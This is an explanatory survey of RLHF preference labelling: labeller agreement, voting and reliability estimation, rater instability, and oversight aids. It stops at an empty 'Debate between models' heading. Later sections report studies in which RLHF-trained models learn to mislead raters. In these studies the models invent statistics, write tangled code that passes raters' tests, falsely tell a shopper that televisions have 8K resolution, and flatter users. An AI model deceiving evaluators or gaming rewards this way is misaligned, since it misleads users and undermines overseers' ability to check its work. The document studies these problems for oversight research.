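The researchers agreed with each other no more often than they agreed with the labellers, so low skill among the labellers cannot be the main reason for the disagreement over summaries. Stiennon and colleagues report that the weakest labellers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries by the same trained model, and that the best labellers agreed with them about 85% of the time on the easiest. When researchers discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Many disagreements may therefore have come from details that one person had missed, although people in a discussion also give way to each other.

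The second group of InstructGPT labellers had not taken the screening test, yet they agreed with each other more often than the screened labellers did. This gives no evidence that screening raised agreement, though it may have improved the labels in other ways, such as the handling of sensitive text. The second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the people who trained it, though both groups came from the same suppliers.

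Anthropic's 63% agreement between researchers and workers is low, and Bai and colleagues call it poor. It comes from about 320 comparisons, so the random uncertainty is roughly 3 points. They suspect the sample was unrepresentative, since their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the rest of the test data. But they had chosen not to teach the workers their own standards, so some disagreement was to be expected.

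### What voting can fix

Suppose that every comparison has a better answer, and that each labeller finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Setting this to 0.73 and solving gives

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2 \times 0.73 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.84$$

So 73% agreement, which sounds low, is what two people would reach if each were right 84% of the time. A majority vote does better. With three labellers, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

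$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.93$$

The same sum for five labellers gives about 97%.

The summary project offers a rough test of this reasoning. On the comparisons that enough labellers had shared, one labeller's choice matched a researcher's 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three matched it 77% of the time. That looks like a meagre return for tripling the cost. But the researchers make mistakes too. If labellers and researchers are each right 83% of the time, which is what 72% agreement implies, a majority of three is right about 92% of the time and should match a researcher on

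$$0.92 \times 0.83 + 0.08 \times 0.17 \approx 0.78$$

of the comparisons, very close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues found. Even a perfect label would match such a researcher only 83% of the time.

Both OpenAI projects gave most comparisons to a single labeller, to save money and to collect more comparisons. The reward model learns from thousands of comparisons at once, so other people's choices on similar pairs tend to offset one person's mistake. Spreading labels across more comparisons also provides more information. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one, a label that is right 84% of the time carries about 0.36 bits of information. Three such labels on three different comparisons carry 1.09 bits, whereas a majority vote of three on one comparison carries 0.64.

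Stiennon and colleagues found that discarding labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels improved it less than confident ones but were still worth including, and leaving out labels from the workers who agreed least with the others did not help.

### What voting cannot fix

The calculation above assumes that labellers make mistakes independently, which may not hold if some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose every labeller gets the same 46% of comparisons right and chooses at random on the rest. Agreement is again 73%, but each labeller is now right only 73% of the time. A majority of three or five is no more accurate, because combining random guesses doesn't improve them. The improvement from 72% to 77% in the summary project shows that its labels were not as bad as that, which the agreement rate alone could not have shown.

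Shared bias is worse. The formula for agreement gives the same result if $p$ and $1-p$ change places, so labellers who are *wrong* 84% of the time also agree 73% of the time. Suppose that one comparison in ten has some feature that misleads people this badly, and that the other nine are ordinary. Agreement stays at 73% throughout, and the votes come out like this:

| Labellers voting | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared bias on one comparison in ten |
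|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 77% |
| 3 | 93% | 84% |
| 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 90% |

On the misleading comparisons, adding voters makes the labels less accurate. One labeller is right 16% of the time, a majority of three 7% and a majority of five 3%. A reward model trained on these labels will learn the bias as if it were a real preference.

Bai and colleagues told workers that lying is not helpful and asked them to reward honest answers, but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, probably because a link makes an answer look well sourced. Anyone who doesn't click on the link will be misled in the same way. Fluent, confident mistakes probably mislead workers too.

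A shared bias can also come from the labellers' instructions. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. Hiring more labellers with the same instructions would have strengthened the habit. Labellers who privately asked the same chatbot which answer was better would also share its errors, however many of them voted.

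Comparing labellers with researchers can expose a labeller bias only if the researchers don't share it, and training labellers until they agree with the researchers makes shared biases more likely. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model follows the researchers' preferences as well as the labellers', because the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about unclear cases.

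### Estimating who is reliable

Majority voting gives careful and careless workers equal weight. A developer who knows the right answers to some questions can test the workers on them, much as Stiennon and colleagues did with their shared training set. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that needs no known answers. It estimates the right answers and the workers' reliability together, using each estimate to improve the other.

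Each worker gets a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix. The entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that worker $j$ gives answer $k$ when the truth is $t$. The table can capture a worker's overall accuracy and habits, such as a tendency to answer "tie" whenever a choice is difficult. The method then repeats two steps.

First, it treats the current tables as correct and works out how probable each possible truth is for each question. If $m_t$ is the share of questions whose true answer is $t$, and worker $j$ answered $y_j$, then

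$$P(t \mid \text{answers}) \propto m_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}$$

Next, it uses these probabilities to update each worker's table. If the true answer to a question is A with probability 0.8, a worker who answered A is credited with 0.8 of a correct answer, and one who answered B with 0.2. The new tables give better estimates of the true answers, which in turn give better tables, and the two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing much.

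For example, suppose the method currently estimates that Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl 60% each. Ana prefers the first answer, while Ben and Carl prefer the second. A majority vote would pick the second. If both answers started out equally likely to be better, the method gives the first a weight of $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$ and the second a weight of $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$. The first answer is therefore four times as likely to be better.

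Nobody supplies the correct answers, so Ana's 90% can only be estimated from how well her answers agree with everyone else's on other questions. The method corrects for carelessness, but it can reinforce a bias that most workers share, because the multiplication assumes that they err independently. If most of them prefer answers with dead links, the method will rate those answers as better and lower the estimated accuracy of the one worker who checked the links.

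In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate each rater's reliability and the most probable preference for each pair of answers. They drop the pairs they judge to be ties and train on the rest with DPO or one of two related methods, SimPO and IPO. They weight each remaining pair according to how far the reliable raters agreed. With equally reliable raters and the scaling constant set to 1, a 5–0 vote has a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote a weight of 0.51, whereas ordinary DPO would give both votes equal weight.

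The test used two public datasets, with 10,461 and 11,824 comparisons, each judged by several people. Simple averaging classed about 12% of the pairs in each dataset as ties. The reliability estimates classed 29% and 32% as ties, so many of the preferences averaging had found were too uncertain to use.

The researchers trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with each of the three methods on each dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, the length-adjusted win rate rose in all twelve cases, by 0.06 to 11.7 points. On Arena-Hard, which uses more difficult requests, the win rate rose in ten of the twelve. With plain DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model and the first dataset, it rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

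Reliability weighting helped most where the usual training had failed. On the second dataset, SimPO cut the 8-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. With reliability weighting the rate was 26.1%, still worse than not training on those labels. The second dataset lacks rater identities, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were one person. This makes its results weaker evidence that the method recognises reliable people. Reliability weights cannot be calculated for most preference data, because only one person labelled each pair.

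### Buying preference data

Most developers now buy preference labels from companies that manage the labellers. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, worth about \$500,000 and lasting six weeks. The developer and the supplier first agree on the instructions, a long document full of priorities and special cases. The supplier then delivers labels in weekly batches. In the first weeks, the developer inspects the labels, points out misunderstandings and changes the instructions. The developer throws away more of this early data than of the later batches because of poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the developer hopes to see the new labels improving the model.

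Standards can also drift during a project as labellers gain experience or new ones join. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons in most batches between summaries from one unchanging model and summaries by Reddit users. A change in the labellers' preference between the two would have meant that their standards had probably shifted, but the preference stayed about the same.

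The schedule is tight because the outputs that people compare should come from the current model or a similar one. The Atari experiments had shown the problem with labels that cover only a beginner's play, and it applies to language models too. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and fitted a reward model to each. They trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to score it. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the two reward models broadly agreed that the policy was improving. After that, the reward model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other did, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit quirks in one half of the data. This test can reveal random quirks but not a bias shared by all the labellers, which would be present in both halves.

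Anthropic therefore collected new labels as the model changed. For about five weeks, it gave the workers an updated model roughly once a week, gathered 22,000 more comparisons and retrained the reward model on all the data so far. The workers clearly preferred the resulting models. But the workers had probably improved over the same period, which could explain part of the gain, so Bai and colleagues also ran experiments that held the amount of data fixed.

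A contract makes this kind of updating hard to manage. Suppliers plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, so a developer whose new model is late cannot easily postpone the labelling. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that reach the final weeks still collecting comparisons of outputs from models they have little confidence in. Labels soon become outdated if a team cannot train on them immediately, and he thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a finished model. Demonstrations are easier to buy, because a well-written answer stays useful when the model changes. Many newer teams avoid these problems by having another language model choose between the answers.

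## Whether raters' answers are stable: the PRISM and PluriHarms data

Measuring how often labellers agree assumes that each has an opinion to report, but a label from someone who chose at random, or who would choose differently tomorrow, looks like any other. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that such labels are common, especially on questions about values. They think developers should find out whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They looked for evidence in two public datasets where the same person had judged similar items more than once.

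### Four kinds of response

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on surveys that asked the same people the same political questions at different times. On several issues, a person's earlier answer was a poor predictor of the later one. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. They can test for them by repeating a question after enough time or enough other questions for the rater to have forgotten the first answer.

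The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) described people who form an opinion only when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. These constructed preferences change with the wording of the question. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate. Rewording a question without changing its meaning can therefore show whether a preference is constructed. Constructed preferences still contain some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater picks one answer in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on it as a weak preference.

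Sometimes the problem is the question or the rating task. Raters may misunderstand the scale, skim the text, or favour whichever answer comes first. Developers can detect this last bias by showing the same pair in reverse order. It is harder to detect when raters interpret a criterion differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, and each may answer consistently, so repeating the question will not reveal the difference. Researchers have to interview the raters, or check statistically whether groups that otherwise answer alike diverge on this one item, and then make the question clearer.

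Finally, a genuine preference stays the same over time and across different wordings of a question, fits the person's related views, and predicts their choices in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the four categories as a rough guide because a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical answers.

### The two datasets

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, of whom 1,396 went on to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each person was supposed to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about a controversial subject. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100,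 which participants did not see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation and offered two replies at each turn. The researchers did not tell participants what makes a reply good, because they wanted to record how people differ.

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the US to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A language model had written 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, at levels ranging from harmless to plainly dangerous. The researchers mostly selected borderline versions, and about 64% of the prompts came from the middle three levels. The raters saw only the requests, not an AI system's replies, so their scores are not preference labels, but safety filters depend on the same kind of judgement.

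### Scores that changed

Ghafouri and colleagues searched both datasets for pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included. A robustness check with a much wider pool of pairs gives 55%, which better matches the published rate of 56% for the median PRISM rater.

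In 44 of the PRISM cases, the rater, prompt, reply and model were the same, yet the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers read these cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement faults and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. A reply that merely repeated the user's words received 47 and 1.

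These cases can't show how common the problem is, because the selection left out identical pairs with similar scores. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could think of a reason to prefer one score to another. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, a result that rule nearly guarantees.

PRISM participants may have given some of these paired scores at the same moment. After the opening turn, they saw two replies from the same model side by side. If the model produced the same text twice, the dataset would contain two scores for an identical prompt, reply and model, and the selection steps did not require the scores to come from different turns. One of the published examples is a reply that mentions the user's plans for investing money, which a model is unlikely to have repeated word for word in a separate conversation.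 Four of the nine published PRISM examples also include a score of exactly 50, which could be because participants rated one duplicate and left the other slider in the middle. This explanation is unconfirmed, but if it is right, many of the 44 cases provide little evidence about whether opinions last.

The PluriHarms evidence comes from only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged the two prompts equivalent in meaning in three pairs, and one prompt more harmful than the other in the remaining four. The 36% figure includes every gap of 15 points or more in all seven pairs, so it includes about 106 judgements in which the rater scored the prompt that the researcher considered more harmful clearly higher. Those judgements count as consistent in the paper's own detailed analysis.

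The three equivalent pairs are a better test. Raters' two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 judgements, and by more than 30 in 17%. One rater gave 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But those requests may not be equivalent. The first includes rapidly increasing the reaction and ignoring alarms, while the second is about maximising power output, and raters scored them 80 and 65 on average. Prompts this similar are probably two versions of one original, written by the language model to differ in harmfulness. On a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, where neither version sounds dangerous, only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart.

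### Dropping the inconsistent raters

To see whether inconsistency affects the final verdict, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater a score for each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, in which the rater had judged at least five prompts:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores}}$$

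Each random set has as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores for prompts on one theme are no more alike than scores picked at random. Most raters had ratios below 1, so their answers had some structure.

The paper's abstract states that filtering out the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but the appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the average scores of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, half of that gap.

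To reach a verdict on each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, with a cut-off of 50 for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, instead of from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the *less* consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The two add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, which may be where the headline figure comes from. An 11% change would still matter to a developer of safety filters, though verdicts on borderline prompts flip easily and PluriHarms has far more of these prompts than ordinary traffic would.

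The ratio is also a questionable measure of inconsistency. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from harmless to dangerous. A rater who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has a higher variance within the theme than one who gives all five about 90. If their scores elsewhere vary equally, the first rater counts as less consistent because they noticed the differences between the prompts. Asking people the same question twice would avoid this problem, but PluriHarms did not repeat its prompts.

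### Disagreement as a difference in values

Researchers who work on pluralistic alignment instead think labels conflict because people want different things. They propose models that adapt to each user, or reward models that predict a range of opinions instead of a single score. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a developer gains nothing by personalising a model to someone's random answers.

PRISM gives some support to the pluralists. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and one Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this is chance, since rankings also varied a good deal between random samples of 100 people. In the US sample, even the most popular model won only 45% of the time against three randomly chosen models answering the same message. Kirk and colleagues also simulated 100 people choosing one model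 for everyone. Non-white participants tended to be worse off when all 100 were white than when the 100 were representative of the population.

The PluriHarms ratings also contain evidence that individual raters hold stable views. Li and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 to predict a rater's scores for 50 prompts from that person's scores for the other 100. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it was given only the group's average scores. Purely random answers could not have produced this improvement, though part of it may come from learning whether someone tends to give high or low scores. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. A person's past answers are therefore probably a better guide to their views than the groups they belong to.

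Real differences in taste are a problem for a single reward model even if every rater is sincere. Suppose an assistant can answer a question briefly or at length. Some raters prefer the brief answer by two points of reward, and the rest prefer the long one by the same margin. By the Bradley-Terry formula, each rater picks their favourite 88% of the time. The reward model is trained only on the pooled labels, so it learns a single gap between the two answers. The last column assumes a starting model that gives each answer half the time, and a drift penalty with $\beta = 0.1$.

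| Raters who prefer the brief answer | Pooled labels for the brief answer | Learned reward gap | Trained policy gives the brief answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% of the time |
| 60% | 58% | 0.31 | 96% of the time |
| 100% | 88% | 2 | Nearly always |

When two equal groups of users prefer different answers, the reward model scores both answers the same and the policy learns nothing. Each group gets the answer it likes less half the time, although both had clear preferences. With a 60–40 split, the policy almost always gives the answer the larger group prefers, so the other 40% of users almost never get theirs. A reward model given each user's group could learn both preferences, and the policy could then give nearly all users the answer they prefer.

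Pooled labels cannot settle the argument between Ghafouri and colleagues and the pluralists, because raters who had no opinion and flipped a coin would produce the same 50% split as two groups with opposite tastes. Asking each rater twice would separate the two explanations. Coin-flippers would repeat their choice half the time, whereas raters with a two-point preference would repeat theirs about 79% of the time ($0.88^2 + 0.12^2$).

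### Filtering and minority views

A developer who drops inconsistent raters may also remove an opinion from the data. In PluriHarms, raters with high inconsistency ratios tended to consider prompts less harmful (the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65), so filtering by the ratio removes mostly permissive raters. Ghafouri and colleagues take the correlation as evidence that inconsistency biases the verdict towards permissiveness, but the data don't show that the stricter verdict is right. Weighting raters by this kind of reliability would have a similar but milder effect.

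There is little sign that filtering would exclude a particular demographic group. In an analysis of 97 raters, no demographic or psychological trait clearly predicted inconsistency, although such a small sample could easily miss an effect in a small minority. In the same analysis, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance in the ratio, and differences between raters for about a ninth. This is a reason to look for unclear questions before excluding people, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reviewing both flagged raters and flagged items before any exclusion. They did not test whether filtering or weighting would improve a reward model.

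### Clear differences in quality

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many RLHF labels are probably sound, particularly when one answer is clearly better. Their evidence also comes only from scores on a 100-point scale, whereas RLHF mostly uses comparisons. Kirk and colleagues chose the slider partly to record how strongly people felt, and acknowledge that it makes a person's own ratings noisier. Someone who scores an answer 87 one day and 54 another might still prefer it to the alternative both times.

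*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to judge the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They often failed to choose an answer again if they had called it only "slightly better" the first time, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better". This fits the concession about clear differences in quality. Instability on near-ties does limited harm because it mostly averages out.

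Stable raters can also disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, no score moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between raters on overall similarity was only 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averages can be stable even if individuals are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, and preferences estimated from two random halves of the data matched almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. Random noise is therefore not a serious problem for the average, but the raters could still share a bias.

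Checking for unstable answers is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements at \$0.50 each adds \$250 to a \$5,000 budget. They also recommend an "unsure" button, similar to the "can't tell" option that the Atari raters had in 2017. If many people press it on the same item, the question probably needs rewriting.

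## Raters short of time who accepted wrong answers

Raters who waver between two similar answers add noise, which mostly averages out. Failing to tell a wrong answer from a right one is more serious, because training may then teach a model to give wrong answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known solutions so they could check whether the answers raters approved were correct.

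### Reading questions and programs

In the reading task, from a dataset called QuALITY, each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers. The model had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, from a dataset called APPS, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

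Both policies were small, with 7 billion parameters, and were trained first to imitate good answers and then with PPO. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, the raters had mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers imitated this by giving a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests. The correlation between this reward and a rater's verdict was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two raters.

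Raters then judged the models' outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per dataset, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 people hired through Upwork could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. A trial stage had removed careless raters from both groups, and raters earned more for correct verdicts.

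| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Raters' acceptance of these wrong outputs rose by about 24 points in the reading task and 18 in programming. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance.

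The raters put in as much effort as before. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for more than 70% of the reading raters and for nine of the ten programmers, though the programming result is only just statistically significant ($p = 0.049$) because there were so few programmers.

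As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled raters far less often. In the reading task, this reward did not improve the models' arguments, and raters often answered that they were unsure.

### What the wrong answers looked like

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. Some switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, and some cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent, and they relied on selective quotes from the passage or on invented evidence that sounded authoritative. In an argument about open-access journals, the model made up statistics about economic benefits, and the rater gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

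The trained model's faulty programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, although training had never used those tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters stopped following the code and relied on their tests. In one case, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full test suite but failed the rater's first test. The trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the suite.

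### Random and systematic error

Random errors make a training signal weaker, while systematic errors can point it in the wrong direction. Suppose raters respond to an answer's quality $q$ but also to some surface feature $f$, such as length or confidence, to which they give a weight $b$. In the Bradley-Terry formula, their choices then follow

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta q + b\,\Delta f)}}$$

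where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers. The reward model that best fits these labels is $r = q + bf$. It has learned the feature as if it were part of quality. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of $b$ but does not make it smaller.

For example, a model might give either a correct answer in a plain tone or a wrong answer in a confident one. The correct answer is worth 0.5 points more. The starting model gives each answer half the time, and the drift penalty has $\beta = 0.1$.

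| Raters | Labels for the correct answer | Learned gap in its favour | Trained policy gives the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge quality alone | 62% | 0.5 | 99% of the time |
| Choose at random in 40% of cases | 57% | 0.3 | 95% of the time |
| Add 0.7 points for a confident tone | 45% | −0.2 | 12% of the time |

The careless raters do little damage if there are enough labels. With 100 labels, chance shifts the 57% by about 5 points up or down, so the wrong answer sometimes gets the majority. With 10,000 labels, the shift is about half a point. The raters who prefer confident answers are almost evenly split between the two answers, yet the trained policy gives the wrong one 88% of the time.

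The policy also has to be able to change the feature. A rater who enjoys questions about sport does no harm, because both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt and the preference cancels out. If raters favour whichever answer comes first, the developer can shuffle the order and turn the bias into random error. But the policy determines the length, tone and formatting of its responses, so training can exploit a bias towards any of them.

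### Confident tone and length

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers with varying assertiveness and asked people to mark the errors. Tone affected how people judged the errors, and they preferred the more assertive answers. When rating their overall preference, people also gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper reports preliminary signs that RLHF makes models more assertive.

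Length has a similar effect. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that the answers people chose in preference data are generally longer than the ones they rejected. The paper also tested ten widely used reward models on detailed, original and concise versions of GPT-4's answers, and all ten gave the shorter versions lower scores. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between length and reward across 4,000 outputs scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

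Some of the preference for longer answers is reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a thorough explanation with evidence takes more words than a vague reply, and that some users ask for detail. Removing the bias can therefore remove useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length skew in preference data, but that two methods of suppressing the skew made reward models less accurate overall. Both methods also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. The paper warns that correcting one bias can shift training pressure to another, because reward models typically rely on several surface features at once.

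### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise the most serious objection to Wen and colleagues' work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that during training the policy usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it. The code cut each reading passage to 482 tokens, which by GPT-4o's judgement left too little text to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage. In the Chatbot Arena version, accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after it, on questions where guessing gives 50%.

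Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version, giving both models the whole passage. They switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before it answered. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they withheld the text again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model.

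Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design, since real raters cannot check a long text in the time they have, and that popular training software often shortens inputs. The first point is a fair defence of the reward model, but it does not explain why the policy could not read the passage, which any developer who wanted correct answers would have supplied. The reading experiment therefore shows that a model trained on a reward that cannot detect errors may learn to persuade, and that its arguments then persuade people who have the text but little time. It does not estimate how often this happens in well-built RLHF.

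The programming result has a different weakness, because training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code, although Chandna and colleagues doubt that it explains most of the effect. The reward came from two easy tests, not human labels, so the experiment is more relevant to automated graders that accept wrong answers than to human raters.

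The short time limits cannot by themselves explain the increase in errors, because they were the same before and after training, though more time would probably have exposed more mistakes. A larger model would get more questions right than the small ones studied and have fewer wrong answers to defend, but it would also argue better. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which an AI adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

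### Ratings given before the outcome is known

A later experiment avoids the main flaw because the policy had all the facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see the features and prices of three products. The customer could not see the features and had to ask the assistant, decide what to buy and rate the service. A larger language model played the customer and supplied the preference labels.

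The researchers scored each decision separately from the rating. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked what the customer needed scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scored 1.

When customers rated the conversation immediately, RLHF steadily raised their satisfaction while the true score fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have been better off buying nothing. The assistant had learned to exaggerate. In one example, it told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two televisions had it, when neither did.

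Liang and colleagues' remedy is to show raters a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the customer's needs, before they rate the assistant. Satisfaction and the true score then rose together. The simulation can be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. In tests with real people, users made better decisions and were more satisfied with the assistant trained this way.

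### Current models

Nobody appears to have repeated Wen and colleagues' before-and-after study with human raters on a leading model of 2026, so it is unknown whether RLHF makes such models more misleading, or by how much. It still could, because raters make the same kinds of mistakes and reward models still learn from surface features. Chandna and colleagues accept that the danger is real and note that it has already occurred in products trained on their users' ratings, where the best-known form is flattery, or sycophancy.

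Recent models can persuade people of false claims when instructed to. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defend one of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject while a judge without expertise questioned it. The model argued for the false statement as often as for the true one. The judges picked the true statement 51% of the time before the conversation and 49% after. This shows how little a rater learns from a single capable adviser that may be wrong. It does not show that training made the model misleading.

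### Help from AI critics

One remedy is to give raters a second model that looks for mistakes. OpenAI trained one, CriticGPT, to comment on problems in code. In McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors, and the models caught more bugs than people paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless".

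The critic models sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones. But OpenAI trained the critics with RLHF, so they may have learned to write convincing criticism as well as correct criticism.

Simpler forms of help have worked less well. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions and a version of GPT-4 that they knew was usually, but not always, right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly. Reading the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it improved people's accuracy when its own answer was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people checked long answers by searching online, which made them more confident even in wrong answers.

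In an earlier study by Bowman and colleagues, the results were more encouraging, and people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked. On factual questions, participants may have answered when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they did not. That advantage will shrink as models gain knowledge.

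### Debate between models

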